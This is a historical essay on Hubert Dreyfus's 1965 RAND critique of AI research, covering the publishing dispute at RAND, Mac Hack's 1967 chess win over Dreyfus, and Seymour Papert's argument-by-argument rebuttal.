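# How AI researchers answered Hubert Dreyfus's "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence": the RAND dispute, the Mac Hack chess game and Papert's rebuttal

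## What Dreyfus claimed, and the dispute at RAND over publishing it

In December 1965 the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, issued *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a ninety-page critique of artificial intelligence (AI) research by Hubert Dreyfus. Dreyfus taught philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), one of the field's main centres. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had one real success early on and then spent centuries on a goal their methods could not reach. The researchers answered with a chess game, a long written rebuttal and a good deal of personal hostility. Before that, the paper had caused a dispute inside RAND, which was slow to publish it.

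The AI programs of the early 1960s played checkers and chess, proved theorems in logic and geometry, translated text word by word and read hand-printed letters. Many of them worked by search, generating possible moves or steps, checking what followed from each, and picking one. Because the possibilities multiply at every step, programmers added heuristics, rules of thumb that let a program skip most of them. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, whose work Dreyfus discussed more than anyone's, also held that people solve problems in much the same way, so a program could serve as a theory of human thinking.

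### Simon's forecasts

In a talk of November 1957, which he and Newell published the next year, Simon announced that machines that think, learn and create already existed. He then made four predictions for the coming ten years. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. And most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about such programs. (Some retellings leave out the music.)

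Dreyfus quoted these forecasts near the start of his paper, two years before they fell due, and hoped that the field would meet in November 1967 to compare them with reality. Meanwhile, he checked their progress. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby had praised a geometry program for finding a new proof that, he said, the greatest mathematicians had missed for two thousand years. Dreyfus found that the theorem was the elementary one that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, and that the proof went back to Pappus, around 300 AD.

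Dreyfus was harsher about chess. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon described a chess program that they had not finished debugging. The same year they announced that they had written a program that plays chess, without mentioning that it still needed debugging. Within a year or two the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the philosopher Michael Scriven were telling other philosophers that machines played respectable chess. The Newell, Shaw and Simon program played poorly in its few recorded games, and a ten-year-old novice beat it in 1960. Dreyfus called the episode a model for studying "the production of intellectual smog" and wrote that the three men had kept silent while the myth grew.

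That is an accusation about the conduct of named people, separate from Dreyfus's arguments about minds and machines. It helps explain the tone of the replies. Seymour Papert of MIT wrote of "defamatory charges against Simon" in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968).

### Early success, then difficulty

Dreyfus went through four branches of the field and argued that each had early success followed by slow progress. In game playing, Arthur Samuel's checkers program had beaten a former Connecticut champion. But nine years after a group at Los Alamos got a program to play chess on a six-by-six board, chess programs could play on a full board only badly. In problem solving, Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theorist had proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. Its successor, the General Problem Solver, handled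 puzzles such as missionaries and cannibals, but in 1962 Newell conceded that most of the problems of organizing such programs remained unsolved.

Translation had the worst record. Five government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on it in ten years, and Anthony Oettinger, who produced the first mechanical dictionary, now thought the outlook for fully automatic, high-quality translation was "grim". Pattern recognition had seen no easy early triumph, and programmers still had to tell most programs which features to look for.

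This is the best-documented part of the paper. Dreyfus took most of his evidence from the researchers' own publications and measured their results against their own expectations. The logician Hao Wang had written a program that proved all 52 of the *Principia* theorems in under five minutes without heuristics. Dreyfus used this to embarrass Newell and Simon, whose heuristics looked unnecessary by comparison. But the example fits his story badly, because Wang's program was also a large advance by a digital computer.

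Dreyfus rejected the reply that the field was at least making progress. If progress meant movement toward the ultimate goal, he answered, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon. *Hubert Dreyfus (1929-2017) The Story of Hubert* (2017), an obituary, makes the climber a monkey and credits the joke to Dreyfus's brother Stuart, based on a later paper.

### What people do and programs do not

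Dreyfus argued that four different branches of AI research stalled because digital computers lack three kinds of information processing, which people use to avoid the difficulties instead of overcoming them.

Dreyfus took the term "fringe consciousness" from William James. It means awareness of things one is not attending to, such as a clock one notices only when it stops. His main example was a chess player thinking aloud for Newell and Simon, who remarks that an enemy rook is undefended and only then begins to count through moves and replies. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a person examines well under a hundred positions before a move, which seemed to Dreyfus far too few for a search of the whole board. He also questioned whether the player had searched unconsciously at high speed, because that would not explain why he stopped at the rook and went on slowly and consciously. Dreyfus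 concluded that cues from all over the board, none of them examined individually, make one region look promising, and that the player "zeroes in" on it before he starts counting.

"Essence/accident discrimination" means seeing what matters in a problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon had described a planning program for logic exercises that first solved a simplified version of the problem and then filled in the details. For this, they sorted the twelve available operations into eight essential ones and four inessential ones. Dreyfus pointed out that they did the sorting themselves before the program began, so the insight was theirs and the machine only did the search that followed.

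"Ambiguity tolerance" is the ability to make a meaning as precise as the occasion needs and no more. Dreyfus borrowed an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a leading machine translation researcher who had become pessimistic about the field. In a story about a child looking for his toy box, readers know that "the box was in the pen" refers to a playpen, because they know roughly how big boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel thought it hopeless to supply a machine with all such knowledge, and Dreyfus added that even a machine with the complete list could not search it in time. Dreyfus thought that recognizing a face or a painter's style takes all three abilities.

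The paper's philosophical sources are more mixed than Dreyfus's later reputation suggests. He drew on Wittgenstein, Pascal, Michael Polanyi and the Gestalt psychologist Max Wertheimer. He also drew on phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience, through Aron Gurwitsch and in a footnote on Maurice Merleau-Ponty's view that intelligence may depend on having a body, which Dreyfus expressly declined to defend there. The paper does not mention Heidegger, who is prominent in his later work. In 1965 Dreyfus attacked a single "associationist assumption", that all thinking breaks down into simple, determinate operations. The four assumptions (biological, psychological, epistemological, ontological) that some summaries attribute to the paper come from his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*.

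Dreyfus made two arguments against it. The first concerned evidence from Newell and Simon, who had compared the General Problem Solver's steps with those of a person solving the same problem and reported a match with five exceptions. Dreyfus replied that Galileo could hardly have announced a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects. The second answered an argument from physics, that a computer could in principle simulate a brain because the brain obeys physical laws and a digital computer can solve the equations that describe a physical process. Dreyfus accepted this but denied that it showed anything about how people think, because a chemical solution settles into equilibrium without calculating, even though a computer would have to calculate to predict the result.

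### The argument for a limit

So far Dreyfus had removed a reason for optimism without proving that AI would fail, and he acknowledged that no one could set a limit on how closely clever heuristics might approximate human results. In the last part of the paper he therefore turned from how information is processed to the information itself, and gave three arguments that some of it cannot be put into a digital computer at all.

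Dreyfus's easiest argument to follow is about betting on horses. A bettor can usually rely on age, jockey and past performance, and Dreyfus allowed that a machine restricted to these might do better than the average handicapper. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner. A machine could never finish examining every such fact, and if it excluded them all, it would sometimes miss the decisive one. Another argument is that a program must separate the essential from the inessential before it can structure a messy problem. If a second program does this for it, that program needs a third, and so on without end. The last argument is that a word's meaning depends on the words around it, whose meanings also depend on context. A program that needs every meaning to be exact before it starts therefore goes in a circle. Dreyfus found the same circle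 in chess, where what counts as "danger" to one piece depends on the situation of the others.

On this basis he divided intelligent activity into four areas.

| Area | Examples | Dreyfus's verdict on digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic: meaning and context do not matter | Learning nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Suitable |
| Simple-formal: exact rules, few enough possibilities to calculate | Tic-tac-toe, nim, checkers, some theorem proving | Suitable; the only unqualified successes |
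| Complex-formal: exact rules, too many possibilities to calculate | Chess, Go, harder theorem proving | Suitable only to a small extent |
| Non-formal: everyday activity without exact rules | Natural language, riddles, recognizing distorted patterns | Unsuitable |

The line between the simple-formal and complex-formal areas is less sharp than the others, and Dreyfus admitted that the difference "need not be absolute". Checkers counts as simple-formal because a program can look far enough ahead to play well, but how far it can look depends partly on the machine's speed. He granted that the obstacle in chess was practical, since a computer could in principle calculate the whole game.

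Dreyfus recommended that researchers change their approach rather than give up. He proposed partnerships in which a person zeroes in and a machine does the counting, and in the long run, research on machines that are not digital. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and, because of that success, kept believing for centuries that their methods could turn lead into gold. People did eventually get gold from lead, Dreyfus noted, but only after they had left alchemy for chemistry and then nuclear physics. The comparison was rude, but in making it Dreyfus granted that AI researchers' goal might be reachable by other methods.

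### Three claims in one paper

It is easy to run together three things that Dreyfus asserted, and both he and his critics sometimes did.

"Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" reported that existing programs had done less than their makers expected, and that no chess program in 1965 could play even amateur chess. A better program written in 1967 would make this report out of date but not false.

Dreyfus forecast that the field was close to its limit, but his confidence varied. In the middle of the paper he wrote that the slowdown suggests the boundary "may be near"; twenty pages later he wrote that it suggests the boundary "is near", and that optimism had become close to self-delusion. He offered little support for this beyond the slowdown itself, which is weak evidence in a field about ten years old. Later readers have often treated the paper mainly as a prediction. *AI prediction case study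 2*, an analysis co-written by Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, does so.

Dreyfus also claimed that digital computers cannot, in principle, handle the non-formal area, whether the boundary is near or far off. It is unclear exactly what he was ruling out. His summary calls for "computers of an entirely different sort", which suggests that he was ruling out digital hardware. Yet he had agreed that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system, including the brain, and objected only that nobody knew the equations and that solving them would take too long. His arguments apply most strongly to programs that work from explicit facts and rules that a programmer has stated in advance. It is much less clear whether they also apply to a digital computer that gets its results in some other way, and much of the later dispute depends on that question.

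### Armer, Simon and the RAND name

Paul Armer, who brought Dreyfus to RAND for a summer, publicly defended AI research. In an essay on attitudes toward intelligent machines, included in the 1963 anthology *Computers and Thought*, he had described intelligence as a continuum along which machines could advance. He wrote that if there was an upper limit, no evidence showed that the machines of the day were close to it. In the alchemy paper, written at Armer's invitation, Dreyfus quoted that passage and rejected it, naming Armer among the people he thought were wrong.

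Most of what we know about Armer's reaction comes from interviews by Pamela McCorduck, who published *Machines Who Think*, a history of the field, in 1979. Armer said he thought he was hiring an impartial critic. He did not know that Dreyfus had already published a half-page objection to a talk Simon gave in 1961. The paper surprised Armer and he held it back, but he eventually decided that disliking a paper's conclusion was no reason to suppress it.

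RAND delayed the paper for at most sixteen months, and probably for much less. According to a note on its opening page, the paper grew out of an informal talk that Dreyfus gave at RAND in August 1964, sixteen months before publication. Some accounts put his summer at RAND in 1965, which would leave only a few months, but they are probably a year off. RAND's hesitation cannot account for all sixteen months, because Dreyfus was evidently still revising in 1965. He cited an article from September 1964 and described Simon's chess deadline as "only two years away".

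Simon accused Dreyfus of playing politics by using RAND's prestige to promote ideas that could not have spread on their own, and he said he resented seeing the RAND name on "that garbage". He had a point about the name, because a reader could easily have taken the paper for RAND's considered judgment of the field. The opening page gives RAND as Dreyfus's address and leaves out MIT, where, according to the obituary, he did not yet have tenure.

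"Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" is RAND Paper P-3244. RAND Papers were less formal than RAND reports and did not go through rigorous peer review. The opening page states that the views are the author's own and that RAND reproduces Papers "as a courtesy to members of its staff". Many accounts call the paper a memo, which confuses it with RAND's Memoranda, a separate series with its own numbering.

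Dreyfus gave another explanation of himself when McCorduck interviewed him in July 1976. In *This Could Be Important*, McCorduck (2019) recalled asking him why he was so angry with AI researchers. The question surprised him, and he guessed that he was attacking in them an excessive rationality that he disliked in himself. Simon's account was very different, portraying him as manoeuvring for prestige, though Dreyfus could have been sincerely angry and also glad to have RAND's name on his paper.

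McCorduck is open in her memoir about not being neutral. She was a close friend of Simon's and thought Dreyfus's contribution to the debate "finally inconsequential". When she prepared an anniversary edition of her history, Dreyfus refused to let her reuse her quotations from his book and talked of suing for defamation. She printed the new edition without them, so it contains less of Dreyfus in his own words than the original.

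Dreyfus's bibliography provides evidence, at least about the RAND name, that does not depend on anyone's memory. It lists other Papers in the same series, including P-1320 and P-2221. In P-1320, Newell, Shaw and Simon renewed the forecasts about theorems and music in 1958 and added reasons for confidence based on chess. In P-2221, Simon wrote in 1961 that the mystery was beginning to dissolve from "intuition" and "judgment".

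## The 1967 chess game: what it tested and what it showed

On page 10 of "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". After he lost to a program, AI researchers quoted those words back at him and left out the rest of the sentence. The full sentence begins with "Still" and ends by noting that the world championship was only two years away, a reference to Simon's forecast. This sentence comes after a short survey of the Los Alamos program, Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704, the Newell, Shaw and Simon program, and a recent attempt by Burton Bloom at MIT.

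This was roughly right in 1965, but Dreyfus made it sound more certain than it was. Four pages earlier he had quoted the judgment that Bernstein's program played two "passable amateur games". His survey also omitted a program that Alan Kotok and other MIT students had written with help from the AI pioneer John McCarthy. According to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*, that program could beat amateurs by 1962. Much depends on which amateurs are meant, since the word covers everyone from beginners to players just short of master strength.

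Dreyfus's most memorable evidence was a ten-year-old novice's win over the Newell, Shaw and Simon chess program, in 35 moves, in October 1960. The story reached a much larger audience on 11 June 1966, when Jacob Brackman wrote about Dreyfus's "lovely paper" in the *New Yorker*. Brackman listed Simon's four forecasts and summed up Dreyfus's answer as "computers can't, and won't". He called the child's win the program's "latest recorded bout" and gave no date, so a game more than five years old seemed recent. The blog Afflictor has a long excerpt from the article, under the title *No Computer Developed In The Intervening Years Has Failed To Play A Stupid Game*. Papert complained in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that popular magazines had gleefully used the story to show that AI was futile.

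### How Mac Hack chose a move

Richard Greenblatt, who wrote Mac Hack, had played chess against university students since third grade. At MIT he gave up chess for computers. On a visit to McCarthy's new laboratory at Stanford, he came across printouts from a match between Kotok's program and a Soviet one. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Richard Greenblatt* (2005), he recalled that the play had horrified him.

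Greenblatt's main objection to Kotok's program was that it considered far too few moves. It looked at the four moves it ranked best, then four replies to each, then three moves, three replies, two moves, two replies, one move and one reply. That makes 576 lines of play, each eight moves deep counting both sides' moves. A program's first ranking of moves is full of errors, and searching only the top-ranked move can't reveal that another was better.

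Greenblatt wrote his program from scratch for the PDP-6, a Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computer, and had it playing within weeks. It chose moves by look-ahead search, with a "plausible-move generator" to keep the search manageable. The generator scored every legal move, using about fifty heuristics based on Greenblatt's knowledge of chess, and kept only the best. The program then tried each of these moves, generated the plausible replies, and repeated the process to a fixed depth. It gave the position at the end of each line a numerical score. It then worked backwards from those scores to choose its move, assuming that each side would pick its best option.

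According to *MacHack Attack*, an article on Chess.com, the generator kept 15 moves at each of the first two levels and 9 at each of the next two. A chess position has about 30 legal moves on average, so a complete search of four levels would cover about 810,000 lines (30 × 30 × 30 × 30). Mac Hack's limits reduced this to at most 18,225 (15 × 15 × 9 × 9). That is more than thirty times the number of lines in Kotok's scheme, though Kotok's lines went twice as deep. The limits were adjustable, and Papert noted that the program could consider every legal move at the first few levels so that it would not overlook simple captures that catch a novice.

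Mac Hack also kept a table of positions it had already examined. The same moves played in a different order often lead to the same position, for example when a player moves a pawn and then a knight, or the knight first. When the program reached such a position again, it could look up the earlier result instead of repeating the work.

This design bears on Dreyfus's claim that digital computers have nothing equivalent to the way a human player "zeroes in" on part of the board. The plausible-move generator did a similar job more crudely, since it had to go through all the legal moves to find the promising ones. Papert drew the same comparison in a footnote but warned readers not to take it too literally. Mac Hack shows that a program could play passably without finding good moves the way people do, but it doesn't show how people find them.

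### How well it played

Greenblatt tested the program in ordinary weekend tournaments at a Boston chess club. His colleagues took a heavy teletype machine to the club in a taxi and connected it to the PDP-6 by telephone. In the first tournament, on 21–23 January 1967, Mac Hack scored half a point from five games, which put its provisional rating near 1240. By Greenblatt's account, it won one game of five in the next tournament, then won three and drew one in the tournament after that.

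A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about nine points out of ten. In the January tournament, Mac Hack lost to Carl Wagner, an MIT student rated 2163, and drew with Conroy, rated 1365. Chess for All Ages (2017), a blog that draws on old issues of *Chess Life*, reports that the US Chess Federation rated the program 1338 in June 1967 and 1493 later that year. Both ratings were provisional, meaning they were based on 10 to 24 games, so the June rating must include games outside the January tournament. The Computer History Museum's catalogue entry, *Greenblatt, Richard oral history* (2005), gives a round figure of 1400 and compares this to a good high-school player.

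By these numbers, Mac Hack was a weak but improving tournament player. Donald Michie, a leading British AI researcher, was therefore badly wrong when he wrote in October 1968 that machines could play chess "at championship level". Dreyfus (1972) quoted him with some relish in *What Computers Can't Do*.

### The game against Dreyfus

Papert and Greenblatt gave different accounts of how the game came about, and both may be right. Papert wrote that he had the pleasure of arranging it. Greenblatt remembered that Gerald Sussman, then a member of the MIT group and later a professor there, brought Dreyfus over and suggested a friendly game.

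The date is harder to fix. Greenblatt said in 2005 that he made his Stanford trip in 1965 and that Dreyfus played before the first tournament. The year is wrong, because he saw printouts on that trip from the Kotok program's match against the Soviet program, which took place in 1966–67. *The Greenblatt Chess Program* (1967), by Greenblatt, Eastlake and Crocker, puts the start of work on the program in mid-November 1966. Papert placed the game while a Dreyfus article published in 1967 was in press, and the online database Chessgames.com, under *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*, also dates it to 1967. If Greenblatt was right about the order of events, Dreyfus lost in the first three weeks of January 1967. But Greenblatt told an interviewer in 1992 that he had not been present at the game, so the evidence can't narrow the date further than early 1967.

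Dreyfus played White, and the game began with the Giuoco Piano, one of the oldest chess openings and among the first that beginners learn. Each side advances the pawn in front of its king, then brings out a knight and then a bishop aimed at the enemy king's side of the board. Mac Hack won in 37 moves, two more than the ten-year-old had needed in 1960. Papert described Dreyfus as "very roundly trounced".

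By all accounts Dreyfus was not a good player. In 1972 he called himself "a rank amateur". Shortly after Dreyfus died in 2017, a chess coach went through the game in *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* and thought even that description too generous, judging him a beginner. Greenblatt said Dreyfus believed he was a lot better than he was.

The game against Dreyfus was a poor test of Mac Hack because it was a single casual game against an opponent with no known rating. The program's win over Ben Landey at the Boston Amateur Championship the same year is much better evidence of its strength. Landey was a regular tournament player whose rating Greenblatt remembered as about 1440, and Mac Hack beat him in 21 moves. The Dreyfus game drew more attention because Dreyfus had written about the failures of chess programs.

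### The quarrel over one sentence

The newsletter of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, reprinted the game. Papert recalled in January 1968 that the editors added no comment except the phrase "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Later accounts say the reprint had a mocking headline, to the effect that a ten-year-old could beat the machine but the machine could beat Dreyfus. Papert's account is earlier, but he may not have counted a headline as comment.

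Dreyfus replied indignantly that SIGART had misquoted him, because he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. Simon wrote to him advising him to recover his sense of humor, which did not answer the complaint.

Papert tried to answer it in a footnote, where he pointed out that "no chess program can" can mean either that no such program exists or that none is possible. He found it "savorously unclear who misread whom". He also asked whether Dreyfus would have written the sentence had he known that a strong program was about to appear, and whether the sentence was a mere statement of fact or one "with an intention and a significance".

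Dreyfus was right about the wording. The word "Still" and the remark about the two remaining years tie the sentence to 1965, and SIGART's extract included neither. He had also written in his introduction that this part of the paper would "simply report the progress and difficulties" in each area. In 1972 he printed the whole passage and called it "a correct report of the state of the art at the time". He was complaining there about Alvin Toffler, who in his bestseller *Future Shock* had taken Dreyfus to mean that no computer would ever play even amateur chess.

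But Papert was right about why Dreyfus included the sentence. It appears under the heading "Signs of stagnation", and Dreyfus went on to use that stagnation as evidence that the field was close to its limit. In his summary, he also forecast that "significant developments" in two of his four areas of intelligent activity, one of which includes chess, would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer. Since Dreyfus reported the failure to support a forecast, he could not fairly say, once the failure ended, that he was only reporting, though he could say that his critics should have quoted the forecast.

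Many retellings have gone further than SIGART did. *MacHack Attack* says Dreyfus asserted that no computer program could defeat even a ten-year-old child. A post on the blog of CASTAC, a group of anthropologists who study science and technology, says he believed that a computer could not beat a human, "even a child". Greenblatt remembered him saying that computers would never be any good at chess. The alchemy paper reports only that a child beat one bad program in one game. That does not imply that no program could beat a child, and Dreyfus did not draw that conclusion. The mistake is easy to understand, because Mac Hack's win makes a much better story if Dreyfus had said it was impossible.

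### What the result counted against

No program could play amateur chess in 1965, but Mac Hack made Dreyfus's report on chess programs out of date. By 1972 Dreyfus more or less accepted this. He called Mac Hack a "reasonably competent program" and rated the computer as "at best a class C amateur". Class C covers ratings from 1400 to 1599, which fits Mac Hack's rating of 1493 in late 1967.

Mac Hack was stronger evidence against Dreyfus's claim that the field had stalled because it was near a limit. Dreyfus had noted that the Newell, Shaw and Simon program had not improved in five years, and he took such delays as a sign of some deep obstacle. Greenblatt's recollections suggest an ordinary reason for the lack of progress at MIT. McCarthy had moved to Stanford and Kotok had gone to work for DEC, and by Greenblatt's account nobody left in the group knew much about chess. He considered McCarthy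 and Kotok weak players in any case. Greenblatt, a good player, had a program in a tournament about two months after he took up the problem. Five years without progress was therefore poor evidence of a limit, though there may still have been one.

In his 1972 book, Dreyfus wrote that AI workers had produced Mac Hack because his exposé had embarrassed them, and that its success had then revived the old claims, with Papert leaping in to defend Simon's chess forecast. Both parts of this account are doubtful. Greenblatt explained that he had seen Kotok's printouts and thought he could do better. Dreyfus's own footnote dates Papert's defence of Simon to a symposium on 7 November 1966, about a week before work on Mac Hack began.

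Dreyfus also argued that the program had stopped improving. He wrote that it had lost every tournament game in the past two years and seemed to have "reached a point of saturation", as one would expect given the limitations of digital computers. He had support from the chess master Eliot Hearst, who wrote in *Psychology Today* in June 1967 that Mac Hack's results gave no reason to revise an earlier verdict that programs were very poor players. But Dreyfus was again inferring a limit on all programs from a pause in one program's progress. That inference had just proved wrong, and the limit he inferred was now several hundred rating points higher. In the same pages he retold the story of the ten-year-old, and a reviewer in The New York Review of Books found it "not very interesting" to hear again about a beaten chess program.

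The game had almost no bearing on Dreyfus's claim that some intelligent activity is beyond digital computers in principle, because that claim concerned activity that, unlike chess, has no exact rules. Even a program that beat the world champion would not have refuted that claim.

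## Papert's rebuttal, argument by argument

In January 1968 Papert, second in command of MIT's robot project, challenged the claim about limits in principle, along with nearly everything else Dreyfus had written about computers. His rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, is unfinished. Its chapters are marked "not for distribution", and its table of contents lists appendices on infinity, chess and brains that never appeared. Besides the alchemy paper, Papert attacked two articles that Dreyfus published in 1967, and he took some of his best examples from them.

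Papert said outright that he was not disputing Dreyfus's conclusions, which he thought banal. He said any taxi driver believed them, and so did his maiden Aunt Agatha, who at least had the honest reasons that machines do not love or make jokes. He complained that people who liked the conclusions praised the papers without checking the arguments. Papert could therefore be right about every argument and still leave open whether computers have the limits Dreyfus described.

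### The bettor at the racetrack

Dreyfus had concluded from his racetrack example that a machine will "sometimes be incapable of performing as well as an intelligent human". Papert answered that any person who is not superhumanly quick-witted, well informed and objective will also sometimes do worse than some other person. He used the term "superhuman human fallacy" for the mistake of crediting people with unlimited abilities and then faulting machines for lacking them.

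Papert also thought that Dreyfus shifted the meaning of "intelligence." In his proof that digital machines cannot be intelligent, Dreyfus used the word to mean infallible intelligence, which makes the conclusion true but harmless. But he criticized actual research using the ordinary meaning, which the proof did not cover.

This reply succeeds against what Dreyfus wrote. Papert could have strengthened it by citing Dreyfus's concession about the average handicapper, but he begins quoting Dreyfus just after those words.

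But the racetrack example contains a better argument, which Papert did not answer. Bettors often miss things, but one who happens to see goldenrod beside the track may remember the horse's allergy at once, apparently without going through everything else he knows about horses. Dreyfus attributed this to "fringe consciousness", a term that names the ability more than it explains it. Since fallible people have this ability, we can ask how a machine would get it without assuming that anyone is superhuman.

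### Circles, lists and illusions

Against Dreyfus's argument that word meanings depend on each other in a circle, Papert offered two equations:

x + y = 101  
x − y = 99

Adding these equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. The same reasoning would imply that nobody could solve them, because x depends on y and y on x, but neither number has to be found first.

Dreyfus saw a similar circularity in the chess notion of "danger". Papert replied that programmers define things in terms of themselves every day. His example was the factorial, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n. The factorial of 0 is 1, and the factorial of any larger n is n times the factorial of n − 1. To find the factorial of 3, a program works down through the factorials of 2, 1 and 0, then multiplies back up to get 6. The circularity is harmless because each step uses a smaller number and the steps end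 at 0.

Papert called Dreyfus's mistake the unthinkable fallacy, which is to declare a procedure impossible because one cannot think how to carry it out. As a point of logic he was right, since mutual dependence alone does not make a procedure impossible. But his examples are much easier than language. The equations state exactly how x and y are related, and nobody could write such equations for the words in a paragraph. Papert admitted that resolving ambiguity in speech, vision and text was "a serious problem", and denied only that Dreyfus had explained why.

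Papert's reply about lists has a similar weakness. He said that Dreyfus's objection to searching an enormous list of facts was like supposing that one must read the whole telephone directory to find a number. One can find a name among a million in an alphabetical list in about twenty steps by repeatedly halving the range, but only if one knows what to look up. In Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen, the useful fact is about the sizes of boxes and pens, which the sentence does not mention. Papert acknowledged a related difficulty when he wrote that almost nothing was known about how quickly a computer could find the stored items most similar to a given one.

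Papert did better with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Dreyfus had written that a machine scanning the figure point by point "will simply perceive the lines as equal". Papert replied that certain real programs were subject to an illusion in the same direction, though perhaps for different reasons. He did not name the programs, but he explained how this could happen. To identify a line, a program has to look at the space around it, and what is there can affect the result. A digital machine might also record the average brightness of a region and so have no explicit value for any single point. This is a counterexample to Dreyfus's assumption that a machine working in discrete steps must make all its information explicit.

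The other picture was the Necker cube, an outline drawing of a transparent cube that seems to flip between two orientations. Dreyfus denied that a machine could interpret it first one way and then the other. Papert pointed to a program by Adolfo Guzman that separated drawings of overlapping blocks into individual objects. It used clues such as T-shaped junctions, where one edge runs into another. Each junction is ambiguous on its own, but the program combined them to interpret the whole scene. Papert said that the program could "very trivially" do what Dreyfus thought impossible.

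Here too, Papert's quotation leaves out the preceding sentence, in which Dreyfus allowed that a machine could analyse the figure as a cube in either of the two orientations. Dreyfus denied only that it could switch between them. But a program could surely report one orientation, then the other, and act differently on each. If Dreyfus meant that the program would not experience the switch, he had moved to a question that Papert excluded at the start by saying he was discussing only what machines can do.

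Papert's best argument is about what it means to say that something can't be formalized. Dreyfus had relied on Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance, that things we call by one name, such as games, need not all share any single trait. Papert asked readers to imagine a sealed computer sorting blocks into two stacks. Observers who don't have the program try to state its rule in terms of edges and faces. They find good approximations but perhaps never the exact rule, and they might conclude that "computers cannot be simulated by programs". Yet the machine is running a program, whose instructions move numbers around in memory and look nothing like "if six edges are seen".

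Dreyfus needed to show that no program could use the word "game" as people do. His only evidence was that nobody can write down the rule for using it as a list of traits, which does not show that a program couldn't.

In a note in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus distinguished facts such as "A man has two hands" from facts about the state of a single switch in the machine, and compared this to the difference between what a picture shows and one of its dots. He was disputing the view of Marvin Minsky, Papert's colleague at MIT, that an intelligent machine would need a very large stock of facts about the world. The sealed computer does not refute an argument against programs built from such facts, but it undercuts the extension of that argument to all digital computers.

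### Twenty moves ahead

Dreyfus had explained the success of checkers programs by saying that one can explore "all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Huston Smith, another MIT professor, repeated this claim in a manuscript he gave to Papert. Papert replied that any of his freshmen could have shown it to be absurd.

A checkers player has about seven legal moves on average, but Papert generously assumed five. That gives 5²⁰ lines of play, or 625⁵. To calculate this without a machine, he rounded 625 down to 512, which is 2⁹, and got 2⁴⁵, or more than 32 trillion, which is about the number of microseconds in a year. 5²⁰ is actually about 95 trillion, so a computer that examined one position every microsecond would need three years to choose one move. With seven legal moves, it would need about 2,500 years.

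| Legal moves per turn | Time for a full search, ten moves deep | Time for a full search, twenty moves deep |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.06 seconds | 58 minutes |
| 5 | 10 seconds | 3 years |
| 7 (checkers) | 5 minutes | 2,500 years |
| 30 (chess) | 19 years | 11 quadrillion years |

*All times assume one microsecond per final position.*

Papert claimed that even three moves per turn would be enough to prove his point. That is an exaggeration for a computer that examines a position every microsecond, since it would need about an hour per move, which is slow but possible. But no computer of 1968 came close to that speed, and checkers has more than three moves per turn, so he was right about the game. He acknowledged that "as many as twenty" might mean twenty or fewer. On that reading, though, the statement no longer distinguishes checkers from chess, because a chess program can also sometimes follow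 a long forced sequence to that depth.

The arithmetic refutes Dreyfus's description of checkers as a game that a machine can simply calculate, but it leaves a very large difference in degree between checkers and chess. On the figures in the table, a full search ten moves deep takes minutes in checkers and nineteen years in chess. Dreyfus himself had said that this difference in degree becomes a difference in kind in practice, a remark that Papert did not quote. Papert would presumably have answered that what is practical changes over time. Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a machine a thousand or a million times larger could do.

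### Stagnation, or a choice of equipment

According to Papert, Dreyfus saw early success followed by stagnation because he had read mainly about early programs. Most of the programs he discussed came from *Computers and Thought*, a 1963 anthology. The alchemy paper's bibliography supports this: ten of its 43 entries are chapters of that book, including the papers on Samuel's checkers program, the Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver. But Papert overstated the point when he wrote that Dreyfus treated the child's 1960 win as the latest event in computer chess, because Dreyfus had mentioned Bloom's newer program.

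Papert also suspected that Dreyfus had mistaken bugs for limits. The early chess programs had played so few games that Papert was almost sure they were full of errors, and he thought Mac Hack might be the first whose real ability one could see. His suspicion is plausible, but he gave no evidence from the programs.

In one of his 1967 articles, Dreyfus noted that MIT's robot arm took minutes to pick up a block, and he concluded that the outlook for playing ping-pong was poor. Papert explained that the delay came from the machine's electronic eye, which was a deliberate choice of equipment rather than a fundamental difficulty. The researchers had chosen a slow type because they could point it at any part of the scene, which made programs easier to write and change. They could replace it once the programs were settled. The time fell by a factor of ten while Dreyfus's article was in press, and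 the same robot had already caught a thrown ball. Papert added that he had started the ping-pong story himself, as a joke.

To replace the single boundary that Dreyfus described, Papert distinguished four kinds of barrier:

- Turing barriers are absolute: no finite machine can do the task.
- Theory barriers come from what researchers do not yet know.
- Economic barriers stop them from trying ideas that might need a hundred years of one programmer's work, or a memory of a billion bits (about 125 megabytes).
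- People barriers come from the shortage of talented researchers.

Dreyfus inferred a Turing barrier from the difficulties he saw, but Papert thought that the main obstacles to a mildly intelligent robot were money and people. The list of barriers is useful because a slowdown looks much the same whichever barrier causes it, so we can't infer from a slowdown that the barrier is absolute.

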